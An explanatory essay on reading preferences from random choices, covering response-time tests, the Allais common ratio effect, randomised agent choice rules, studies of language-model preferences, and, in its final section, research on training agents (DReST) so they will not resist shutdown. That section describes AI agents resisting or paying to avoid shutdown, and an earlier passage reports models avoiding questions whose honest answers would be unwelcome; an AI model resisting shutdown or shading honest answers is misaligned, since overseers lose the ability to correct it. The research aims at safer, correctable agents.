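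Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies evenly over a range. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has a slightly higher average utility because they like it a lot when they choose it. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that they prefer the sure payment.

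Response times can help because people generally decide more slowly when the options are close. They take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are similar, and to choose between two colours when they like them about equally. One explanation is that the brain gathers noisy evidence about the options until one is clearly ahead, which takes longer when their values are similar. Chabris and colleagues asked people to choose between money now and money later. Estimates of how heavily people discounted the future were nearly identical whether the researchers used the choices or only the response times.

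Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore assume that the stronger the pull in either direction, the faster the agent chooses. They don't assume anything about how much faster. Let F(coffee, t) be the share of the agent's coffee choices that it makes within t seconds, and F(tea, t) the same for tea. Their main theorem is that the data reveal a preference for coffee if

F(tea, t) ≤ [P(coffee) / P(tea)] × F(coffee, t) for every t,

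and that the preference is strict if the two sides differ for some t. With a 90/10 split, the ratio in brackets is 9. Multiplying both sides by 0.1 gives a simpler way to put the condition. Whatever deadline the observer picks, the agent must have chosen coffee at least as often as tea among the choices it made by then.

The choices made within t seconds are those where the pull has at least a certain strength, s. If coffee is chosen at least as often as tea by every deadline t, then for every s, a pull of at least s towards coffee is at least as likely as a pull of at least s towards tea. The average of V is the first probability minus the second, summed over all strengths s, so it can't be negative.

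Suppose 20 of the agent's coffee choices and 1 of its tea choices each took at most one second, 60 and 4 took at most three seconds, and 85 and 8 took at most six, with coffee ahead at every moment in between. Then the condition holds, so the 90/10 split reveals a preference for coffee. The tea choices don't have to be slower than the coffee choices. If the agent made 5 of its 10 tea choices within a second but only 10 of its 90 coffee choices, coffee would still be ahead at that point.

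Now suppose the agent takes about half a second whenever it chooses tea and about five seconds whenever it chooses coffee. The choices made within one second are ten teas and no coffees, so the condition fails. If the strength of the pull is inversely proportional to the time taken, tea's pull is ten times as strong as coffee's. That just outweighs the agent choosing coffee nine times as often, so the agent prefers tea on average. If the strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the time, tea's pull is only about 3.2 times as strong, and the agent prefers coffee on average. Both assumptions fit the data, so the observer can't tell which drink the agent prefers on average.

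The example of the agent with changing tastes left this question open, because the host needed to know whether having the right drink mattered more than nine times as much on a tea morning as on a coffee morning. Timing can sometimes settle the question in favour of coffee, but never in favour of tea on this test, because coffee is always ahead once the agent has finished all 100 choices.

If the noise is symmetric, as in the logit and Thurstone models, the condition always holds for the better option, so an observer who trusts one of those models loses nothing by using the test. With symmetric noise, the observer can also use timing to rank two drinks that the host has never offered together. Suppose the host offers coffee or juice 100 times, and tea or juice another 100 times, and the agent usually turns down the juice. If we order the coffee choices from fastest to slowest, and do the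 same for the tea choices, the agent prefers the drink whose fiftieth choice was faster.

### How well timing predicts choices

The 2021 version of *Time Will Tell* applied this ranking method to choices between snacks. The method correctly predicted 81% of choices between pairs left out of the analysis, according to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023). Their paper, *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, applied the method to two existing sets of choices between lotteries. The method correctly predicted 76% of the left-out choices in one set and 72% in the other, while standard methods that assume a particular form of utility and noise predicted at most 60% and 59%.

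These results are good evidence that timing contains information about preferences. They are weaker evidence for the main theorem, because the lottery predictions relied on symmetric noise, which the theorem does not assume. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also tested a method for predicting exact choice frequencies, which requires the extra assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair of options. That method had no advantage over standard ones. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) extends the general approach to what else an observer can learn about hidden values from timing, under different assumptions about how the two are linked.

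The theorem allows noise of any shape as long as it averages zero, which rules out a steady bias towards one drink. The half-asleep agent has such a bias. It grabs the nearer cup, coffee, almost at once on 90 mornings, and on the other ten it wakes up, looks at the tray and slowly chooses tea. Coffee is ahead at every deadline, so anyone using the test would conclude that the agent strictly prefers coffee, although it prefers tea. Here a quick choice is a sign that the agent didn't compare the drinks. Giving it more time every morning, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest, might expose the mistake.

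Random delays are less of a problem if they are unrelated to which drink the agent wants. If the agent sometimes has to put down a book before answering, its recorded times will be noisier, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that with symmetric noise in the values, the condition usually still holds. If the tea is at the far end of the table, however, the times will be misleading because tea takes longer to reach.

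### Letting people choose both

An observer who can still design the experiment could let the agent tick both drinks. Gerasimou let participants in the gift-card experiment tick more than one option in this way. Participants who had ticked only some of the options on the menu that determined their reward then made a final choice from that menu. They lost part of their cash payment if they chose an option they hadn't ticked earlier.

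Letting people tick both drinks works well for a menu of two, because ticking both means accepting a random draw between them. Someone who chooses coffee 90% of the time and ticks only coffee is therefore probably not indifferent, and their occasional choices of tea in the repeated offers look more like mistakes.

Larger menus are harder to interpret. On menus of three, participants ticked exactly two options 47% of the time, far more often than the 16% who ticked both options on menus of two. This must be partly because a third option gives more chances of a tie. But participants can also tick a favourite and a runner-up without penalty, since they can still take the favourite at the end. Someone whose tastes change has a good reason to do this. If the menu is coffee, tea and juice, they can tick coffee and tea and decide on the day, instead of ticking only coffee and having to pay to change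 their mind.

People took 7.6 seconds on average to tick both options on a menu of two, and 5.8 seconds to tick one. We would expect this difference if people tick both when the options are close in value, but Gerasimou points out that the second tick also takes time.

The ticks were inconsistent enough that Gerasimou had to discard, on average, about 11 of a participant's 50 choices before a complete ranking could explain the rest. The 100 participants counted as close to maximising a ranking were those who needed 15 or fewer choices discarded. That is a generous standard, although none of 10,000 simulated participants who ticked at random needed fewer than 25 discarded. Letting people tick both options doesn't remove the noise from their choices, so an observer who wants a ranking still has to decide how many choices to treat as errors.

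### Comparing frequencies and comparing majorities

Economists often want to know whether someone's preferences are consistent across two menus, and randomness makes that hard to judge too. The best-known case is the common ratio effect, a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure payment of 16 to an 80% chance of 21, but prefer a 20% chance of 21 to a 25% chance of 16. The second pair is the first with all the chances of winning divided by four, so an agent that follows expected utility should have the same preference both times.

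When choice is stochastic, a researcher can test for the effect in two ways, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) call the weak and strong paired choice tests in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. The weak test rejects expected utility if people choose the safer option more often in one pair than in the other. The strong test rejects it only if the safer option gets most of the choices in one pair but not in the other.

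The weak test can be biased against expected utility when the variation comes from noise. Suppose the host offers a choice between a ticket with a 25% chance of a coffee and a ticket with a 25% chance of a tea, and a losing ticket wins nothing. For an agent with fixed values and logit noise, cutting both chances from 100% to 25% also divides the gap in value by four, from 2.20 to 0.55. If the noise stays the same size, the agent will choose the coffee ticket only 63% of the time, down from 90%, even though its expected-utility ranking hasn't changed.

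If the agent's tastes instead change from day to day and it follows expected utility, it ranks the coffee ticket above the tea ticket whenever it ranks coffee above tea. It therefore takes the coffee ticket 90% of the time, and the weak test gives the right answer. Echenique and Tserenjigmid regard this as the more natural way to add randomness to expected utility, because the agent follows the theory on every occasion. When independent noise changes each lottery's value, the resulting values almost never fit expected utility, and the agent may even take a lottery that is worse in every respect.

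The strong test is unbiased in both cases, since 90% and 63% are both majorities for coffee. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that it stays unbiased under several other models, including He and Natenzon's, in which some pairs are harder to compare than others. If people also misjudge the probabilities, the proof needs further assumptions, mainly that the errors are symmetric around zero.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues proposed avoiding the weak test's bias by asking people how much money each lottery is worth to them. They found little systematic evidence of the common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort these valuations too. If it affects utilities and the agent is risk-averse, the average valuations of the two lotteries can differ by any amount even though the agent follows expected utility.

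By the strong test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, each pattern appeared about 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say the effect was less common there partly because earlier researchers had concentrated on the lotteries most likely to produce it.

The strong test is cautious, so it misses real changes that don't cross 50%. It also tests whether someone follows expected utility, not whether their majority choice is the one they prefer on average. The person whose attitude to risk varied would take the sure payment 60% of the time both before and after the host divided all the chances by four. They would pass the strong test, but an observer would still be wrong to conclude that the sure payment had the higher average utility.

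Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used response times instead of relying on majorities. They gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries to choose between, repeating each pair 11 times, and applied the theorem from *Time Will Tell* to every student and pair. The timing condition revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases, and the revealed preferences quite often switched in the way the common ratio effect predicts. Since the condition allows for noise of any shape that averages zero, such noise can't explain those switches. The remaining cases don't count for or against the effect, so the researchers could establish only a minimum for how common it is.

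### Requiring every choice to agree

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard for judging what is good for someone whose choices conflict. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe it, a preference counts as revealed only if the person's choices agree across menus and across the ways of presenting them. Under the strict version, coffee is better for the person than tea only if they never choose tea when coffee is available.

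By this standard, the host can't conclude that either drink is better for a 90/10 chooser, because the agent chose coffee 90 times and tea ten times. This resembles the view that any mixing shows the absence of a strict preference, but Bernheim and Rangel's standard concerns what an outsider may conclude about the agent's welfare. If the host treats the 100 offers as made under 100 slightly different conditions, the standard leaves the drinks unranked, and the host has no grounds for taking tea off the tray.

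Bernheim and Rangel also allow an observer to set aside choices made when the person misunderstood the options. If the host learns that the agent reached for coffee on those ten mornings and picked up the wrong cup, the tea choices no longer count, and coffee is better for the agent. The tea choices still count if the agent looked at both cups and wanted tea, so the host has to find out why the agent took the tea to get a ranking from this standard.

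## Artificial agents whose choice rule is itself random

When the agent is a computer program, the host may be able to read its code to find out why it sometimes takes tea. Programmers often make an agent's choices random on purpose, for instance so that it keeps trying options it knows little about. The code then contains a rule that turns the agent's values or beliefs into choice probabilities. At least five well-known rules can produce exactly 90% coffee and 10% tea, and the split means something different under each.

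### Five ways to program a 90/10 split

The simplest rule is a weighted tie-break. The agent assigns coffee and tea the same value, and its code breaks ties by choosing coffee 90% of the time. Since the agent prefers neither drink, the split shows only how the programmer weighted the tie-break.

Under an epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the drink with the highest value, but on a fraction ε of occasions it picks at random from the whole menu. If ε is 0.2, it takes coffee 80% of the time because coffee has the highest value, and another 10% of the time by chance. The arithmetic is the same as for the tremble model, but here the random picks are experiments rather than mistakes. Again, the split shows that the agent ranks coffee above tea, but not by how much.

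A softmax agent chooses each drink with probability proportional to the exponential of the drink's value divided by a temperature. A 90% share of coffee means the gap in value is 2.20 times the temperature, as in the earlier logit calculation. The split therefore shows which drink the agent values more and how large the gap is relative to the temperature.

Thompson sampling is for agents that are unsure how good their options are. On each occasion, the agent draws one possible value for each drink from its beliefs and takes the drink with the higher draw. It therefore takes coffee with a probability equal to its degree of belief that coffee is better.

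Suppose each cup either pleases the agent or doesn't, and the agent starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each drink. It has had eight coffees, all good, and has never tried tea. It now expects coffee to succeed 90% of the time. Since every rate is still equally likely for tea, the agent's credence that tea's rate is lower than coffee's is also 90%, so it chooses coffee 90% of the time. The split stays at 90/10 only if the agent stops learning from what it drinks. Otherwise, one good tea would lower coffee's share to 82%, and one bad tea would raise it to 98%.

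An agent can be 90% confident that coffee is better and still expect more value from tea. For example, it might think there is a 90% chance that coffee is worth 10p more than tea and a 10% chance that tea is worth £1 more. It would then take coffee nine times in ten, although tea is worth 1p more on average.

An agent may also randomise so that an opponent can't predict it, as poker programs do. Suppose a flatmate guesses each morning which drink the agent will take, steals the cup if the guess is right, and values a stolen tea nine times as much as a stolen coffee. If the agent took tea more than 10% of the time, the flatmate would always guess tea, and if it took tea less often, the flatmate would always guess coffee. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the agent takes coffee 90% of the time.

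The agent may like tea twice as much as coffee. The flatmate will then guess tea two times in three, which makes the agent indifferent between reaching for tea and reaching for coffee, even though it prefers tea. The 90% comes entirely from the flatmate's tastes.

The host can tell most of these agents apart by improving the tea a little.

| Rule | Source of the 90% | What the split shows | Effect of slightly better tea |
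|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tie-break | weights in the code | no ranking | always takes tea |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 80% on purpose, 10% by chance | coffee ranks higher | no change until tea overtakes coffee, then 10/90 |
| Softmax | value gap of 2.20 temperatures | coffee ranks higher, and by how much relative to the temperature | takes tea slightly more often |
| Thompson sampling | 90% credence that coffee is better | a belief | takes tea more often, by an amount that depends on its beliefs |
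| Equilibrium mixed strategy | the opponent's payoffs | indifference between the two actions | no change, or takes tea less often |

The last agent takes tea less often if the flatmate also likes the improvement, because tea is then more likely to attract a thief.

### Changing the temperature

With softmax, a programmer can change the split by adjusting the temperature, without changing the values. If coffee's odds are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, so the agent takes coffee 98.8% of the time. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, so it takes coffee 75% of the time.

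The agent assigns the drinks the same values as before, so it would be odd to say that its preference between them has changed. The temperature affects only how reliably the agent acts on those values. If any mixing shows the absence of a strict preference, the agent is indifferent at all three temperatures but would strictly prefer coffee at a temperature of zero, where softmax always picks the highest value. A programmer could then create or remove a strict preference by adjusting a setting that has nothing to do with coffee or tea.

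The temperature can also be part of what an agent wants. For the agent with an entropy bonus, it measures how much the agent values mixing. Raising it changes which mixture of drinks the agent likes best, but the agent still prefers coffee for certain to tea for certain.

Language models choose their words by softmax, and treating the temperature as noise is more natural here. A neural network gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate step divides the logits by the temperature and draws a token at random. The temperature therefore doesn't affect the logits the network computes for a given text.

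The formula is exact only when the model answers with one token. Many models write out their reasoning first, and the temperature affects every word of it. If the reasoning favours coffee nine times in ten and the model always follows it, the final token adds almost no randomness. Lowering the temperature might still change the split, but not by the amount the formula predicts.

A model's favourite options seem fairly stable. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, sampled nine models' choices of air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly, and the overall patterns persisted when the temperature changed. But observers can't always vary the temperature. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no temperature control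 and run at a fixed setting that the provider chooses.

### Making models do the task they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 language models at a temperature of 1. Most earlier studies had asked models what they would prefer without giving the answer any consequences. In this one, a model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it had chosen. The tasks were shorter and longer versions of the same job, questions to answer, or pieces of professional work. (The software cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.)

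To get a ranking from the choices, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for pairs, with an extra term for position. Each task has a score β, and if task i comes first in the prompt,

P(i, {i, j}) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j + α)).

If i comes second, the sign of α changes. A positive α means the model favours whichever task comes first. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. It applies a small penalty to large scores, because otherwise a task that always won would get an infinite score.

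Wang and colleagues convert the scores to Elo points, the scale for rating chess players, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174. On this scale, a 90/10 split is a difference of about 382 points. The gap between a model's most and least preferred kinds of question was typically over 600 points, and a 600-point gap corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the preferred one. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This lowered a question's score by about 310 points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time.

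The position bias could be very large. When choosing between professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one listed by 964 points, which means odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. On these tasks, the bias averaged 417 points among models that answered without reasoning first and 101 among the others.

The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, but that alone wouldn't reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose a model prefers coffee by 382 points and has a bias of 964 points towards the first option. It takes coffee almost every time when coffee comes first, but only about 3% of the time when coffee comes second. Overall, it takes coffee about 52% of the time, which looks like a tie. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the 382 points by treating the two orders separately.

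Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had stronger preferences and formed fewer cycles. They counted cycles in the raw choices, so position bias could have caused some of them. When they excluded the most biased models, the link between capability and fewer cycles weakened somewhat for questions and was no longer clear for professional tasks. They argue that cyclic choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the concern is whether someone could exploit the model, but a cycle caused by position bias is weak evidence of how the model ranks the tasks.

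Temperature also affects how often cycles occur. Suppose a model scores coffee 2.20 above tea and tea 2.20 above water. If it chooses once from each of the three pairs, its choices will form a cycle about 2% of the time at temperature 1 and 11% at temperature 2. More capable models might therefore produce fewer cycles only because their scores are further apart relative to the noise.

### Reading preferences from the logits

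Researchers who can see a model's logits don't need to repeat an offer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between two investments by answering with a single letter. The prompt gave each investment's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven models with publicly available weights, the researchers read the logits for "A" and "B" directly. For the other five, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

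If we treat a softmax model's logits as utilities, the model chooses by Luce's rule. This makes it equivalent to Thurstone's agent with double exponential errors, where the temperature sets the size of the errors. But an observer can read the model's utilities directly instead of inferring them from its choices.

Reading the logits gives the observer limited extra information about the model's preferences. The gap between two logits is the temperature times the logarithm of the odds, so at a temperature of 1, a gap of 2.20 is equivalent to a 90/10 split. Reading the logits removes the uncertainty of estimating that split from a finite sample, and it shows that the randomness comes from the final draw. But the gap includes everything that makes the model more likely to write "A", even if it is unrelated to the investments.

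To remove position bias, Buchanan and Foster show each pair in both orders and take half the difference between the two logit gaps. If coffee is 2.20 better than tea and the model has a bias of the same size towards the first option, the gap between the first and second options is 4.39 when coffee comes first and zero when tea does. Half the difference is 2.20, which matches coffee's advantage without the bias.

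The paper then assumes that an investment's utility is its expected return minus β times its expected squared return, where a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimate of β is a ratio of these two terms' effects on the logits, so the temperature cancels out. Using biscuits as the unit for measuring a preference for coffee works for the same reason. All 12 models were risk-averse, and β varied almost fourfold among them.

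The models also differed in how strongly utility affected their logits. One unit of utility moved the logit by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B but by only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. At the same temperature, Gemma would choose far more consistently than Llama even if both ranked every investment identically. Running all models at a temperature of 1, as Wang and colleagues did, therefore doesn't make their choices equally noisy.

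Buchanan and Foster also ran six diagnostics to check whether it makes sense to treat the logits as utilities. A perfect score is 1.

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Scores across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the model always answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | it takes either of two identical options equally often | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | it favours an option with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
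| Continuity | as one option gradually improves, the model passes through a tie | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | its favourites from separate pairs form a ranking | 0.857 to 1 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | adding a clearly worse option leaves the odds between the others unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

An agent that takes the first of two identical cups 90% of the time would score 0.2 for reflexivity. Most of the models scored below 0.2, so they chose between identical investments almost entirely by position. These results support the point that an indifferent agent can split its choices very unevenly.

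An agent that follows Luce's rule would get a perfect score for independence, but a language model can follow softmax at every step and still get these low scores. Softmax keeps the odds fixed only among the tokens that could follow a given prompt. Adding a third investment changes the prompt, so the network computes new logits for the first two. The odds between them can then change, which violates Luce's axiom.

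The completeness score doesn't test whether preferences are complete in the sense of choice theory. A model with a preferential gap between two investments would still have to answer "A" or "B", and would then get the maximum score. *Mind the Gap* (2026) deals with this by also letting models answer "Equal" or "Depends", much as Gerasimou let people tick both gift cards. It leaves these answers out of the rankings and reports separately how often models give them.

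### Cycles that independent noise can't explain

If a model's choices form a cycle by chance, the cycle should disappear when the model makes each choice many times and the observer looks at the majorities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare all pairs of 50 items repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. They did this for four sets of items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, cities and isotopes. The last two sets involved factual comparisons, of the cities' populations and the isotopes' half-lives.

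If every item has one fixed value and independent noise of the same kind disturbs each comparison, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. All seven models violated this condition by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, gpt-oss-20b usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking with independent noise cannot produce such a cycle of majority choices.

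Chawla and colleagues describe this as evidence against "random utility models", but they use the term only for models with one set of values and independent noise. Their own explanation is a random utility model in the general sense, and such models can produce cycles of majorities, as in Condorcet's three rankings.

It assumes that a language model has several orderings and draws one of them for each comparison. The model then flips a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows Luce's rule. Within one ordering, this gives

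P(i, {i, j}) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)),

where θ is an item's score in that ordering. The coin flips work like the random picks in an epsilon-greedy rule, and they have a large effect on what a 90/10 split implies. If the agent flips a coin 10% of the time, the gap in scores is 2.83 instead of 2.20. If it does so 20% of the time, no finite gap is large enough, because even an infinitely better drink would get only 90% of the choices.

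Chawla and colleagues found that, on held-out pairs, models that allowed several orderings usually predicted choices at least as well as models that allowed only one. But several orderings can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity in the car dilemmas even though the fit found only one ordering for it there. As He and Natenzon showed, an agent with a single ranking can violate this condition if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Such differences in difficulty couldn't explain a cycle of majorities, but correlated noise might, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from multiple orderings.

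Some of the orderings also reflect beliefs rather than preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. The researchers call this "structured confusion", and it shows that variation in a model's beliefs can produce the same pattern as variation in its values.

If a model has several orderings, a single ranking can misrepresent them. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for choices that depend on a context the observer can't see. If all pairs are equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their average win rate, not their average value. It would rank coffee above tea for an agent that slightly favours coffee on 90 mornings out of 100 and badly needs tea on the other ten.

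### Beliefs and evaluations behind the choices

As the Thompson sampler shows, an observer may need to know what an agent believes before inferring what it prefers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for both a medical diagnosis and the probability that the patient was ill. Suppose a model must choose between "ill" and "not ill" and minimises expected harm. If it diagnoses an illness it considers 25% likely, it must treat a missed illness as at least three times as bad as a false alarm. If it considers the illness 50% likely, the same diagnosis implies only that a missed illness is at least as bad. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with their stated probabilities and a fixed weighting of the possible errors, but the models described that weighting poorly.

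Developers face the same problem when they train an artificial agent on people's choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure on its right, but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left will bring it back on the right. The person therefore prefers the robot to move left. An agent that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that the person values going left for its own sake.

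A ranking that predicts one kind of choice may fail to predict others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026), rankings based on some of a model's pairwise choices predicted an average of 94.4% of the rest. But the researchers found no reliable effect when they tried to use these preferences to motivate models to work better.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models playing three games in which players' interests conflict. They estimated each model's preferences together with its noise, its lapses and its tendency to repeat itself. Preferences estimated from standard economic tests didn't consistently predict how models played, but estimates from one game did help predict play in the others. The preferences a test measures may therefore depend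 partly on the test itself.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of an evaluation, from inside the network. It reports a pattern of activity in two models that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. When a new prompt changes the model's preferences, the pattern changes too. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening or weakening the pattern also changed the model's choices. This resembles the earlier test of whether choices would change if the evaluation did, although the pattern might represent the decision itself rather than a comparison that leads to it.

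Gilg and colleagues also had the models play different characters. The pattern they had found in the helpful assistant still predicted and influenced choices when a model played an evil character, whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. A 90/10 split from a language model may therefore reflect the preferences of the character it is playing, and a different prompt could reverse the split without changing the network.

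## Defining a lack of preference as random choice in agents meant to accept shutdown

Random choice usually makes it harder to find out what an agent prefers, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley and several coauthors want to train AI agents to choose randomly between running for a short time and running for a long time. They think such agents will, under certain conditions, let people switch them off.

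An agent with goals that its developers didn't intend might resist shutdown, because it can pursue most goals better while it is running. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) cite theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often have a reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown. One of those conditions is completeness, so they propose training agents with incomplete preferences. A "run" is everything the agent does until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

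Such an agent might prefer a long run with two coins to a long run with one, and have no preference between either long run and a short run with one coin. As with tea and the two coffees in the sweetening test, this lack of preference has to be a preferential gap, because the short run can't be exactly tied with both long runs if the agent prefers one of them to the other.

### The definitions and the reasons for them

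Thornley and colleagues define their terms by what an agent would do if X and Y were the only options:

- The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X deterministically, which means every time.
- The agent lacks a preference between X and Y if and only if it would choose between them stochastically.

Under this definition, an agent that takes coffee 90% of the time has no preference between coffee and tea. This matches the view that any mixing shows that an agent has no strict preference. The host could test that view by adding a biscuit to the tea, but here the conclusion is true by definition.

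The paper gives four reasons for these definitions. Behavioural definitions are common in decision theory. They also let researchers use "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, and behaviour is what matters most when people want to switch an agent off. The definitions fit how we describe people, too: if someone chooses X over Y 60% of the time, we are inclined to say they lack a preference. The paper's most important reason is that agents that lack a preference about run length in this sense will plausibly not resist shutdown.

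The third reason is much weaker at 90% than at 60%. If someone orders coffee nine days in ten, a friend fetching them a drink would bring coffee, and would probably say they prefer it. Our intuition seems to depend on how lopsided the split is. Under the logit form, a 60% share implies a gap in value of only 0.41, compared with 2.20 for a 90% share. An intuition that changes gradually between 60% and 100% gives little support for drawing a line at exactly 100%. The other reasons don't depend on the percentage, so the definitions can still be useful as technical terms.

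Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definitions in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They also discuss an alternative definition, under which an agent lacks a preference if it would stick with the status quo, but object that some choices have no clear status quo. The host's tray is an example, since the agent holds neither cup when it chooses.

### Rewarding the agent for variety

Thornley and colleagues train agents with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small world many times and earns less for run lengths that it has already chosen often. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

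λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run before the discount.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can. Its first run earns 1. Its second run earns 0.949 if it repeats the first length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that remembered its first run would alternate, so the designers hide its earlier choices from it, and it has to use the same probabilities each time. An agent that always picks the same length earns 0.949 in the second run. One that splits 90/10 repeats the first length 82% of the time and earns 0.968 on average, while one that splits 50/50 averages 1.001.

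Thornley and colleagues prove that, with two or more runs, an agent that maximises its expected reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as it can at each length.

They measure how randomly an agent chooses between lengths by the Shannon entropy of its choices. If p is the probability of each length,

neutrality = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all the lengths).

With two lengths, a 50/50 split scores 1 bit, a 60/40 split 0.97, a 90/10 split 0.47 and a 99/1 split 0.08. An agent that always picks the same length scores zero. The paper presents this score as the extent to which an agent lacks a preference, but the definition doesn't allow for degrees. Agents that split 60/40 and 90/10 both lack a preference under the definition, yet the second agent's neutrality score is less than half the first's.

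### Agents that collect coins

In the paper's main example, the agent moves around a grid for four steps, or for eight if it presses a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. After 131,072 runs, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin available in both short and long runs.

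Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by m, so that one length could yield much more reward than the other. One coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89/11, so a 90/10 agent falls just short. But Thornley and colleagues think agents with "not-too-biased" probabilities would still plausibly accept shutdown, and Cullen and colleagues say the theory requires only non-trivial neutrality. A 90/10 split seems to meet that looser standard.

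The first DReST agents each learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, made by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 designs, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored zero. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the length they chose, about 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

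### From choosing at random to never paying

Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent trained in this way would resist shutdown half the time. They argue that an agent in the real world never chooses between definite run lengths. Resisting shutdown might raise its chance of a long run from 1% to 99%, but a short run and a long run are both possible whether or not it resists. A competent agent shouldn't give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

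Resisting shutdown also uses resources, at least time and energy, that the agent could have spent on its goals. The agent's willingness to give up resources to make one run length more likely than another is therefore what matters.

Thornley and colleagues expect capable agents to follow a principle they call "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". If an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it won't give anything up to shift probability among them. The principle applies only when every outcome is possible with or without the sacrifice.

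Suppose a shop gives away ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Now suppose customers may choose a flavour on Mondays but must use the wheel on Tuesdays. Someone who still uses the wheel on Monday but pays a bribe on Tuesday is behaving oddly, because they are paying for something they could have had for free the day before.

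The paper turns this idea into a proof, which we can illustrate with coffee and tea. On Mondays, the agent chooses freely and takes coffee 90% of the time. On Tuesdays, a host serves coffee or tea with equal probability, but will make coffee 90% likely for 10p, and the agent always pays. Over 100 weeks, the agent gets about 180 coffees and 20 teas and pays £10. If it took coffee every Monday and paid on only 75 Tuesdays, it would get the same number of each drink on average and save £2.50.

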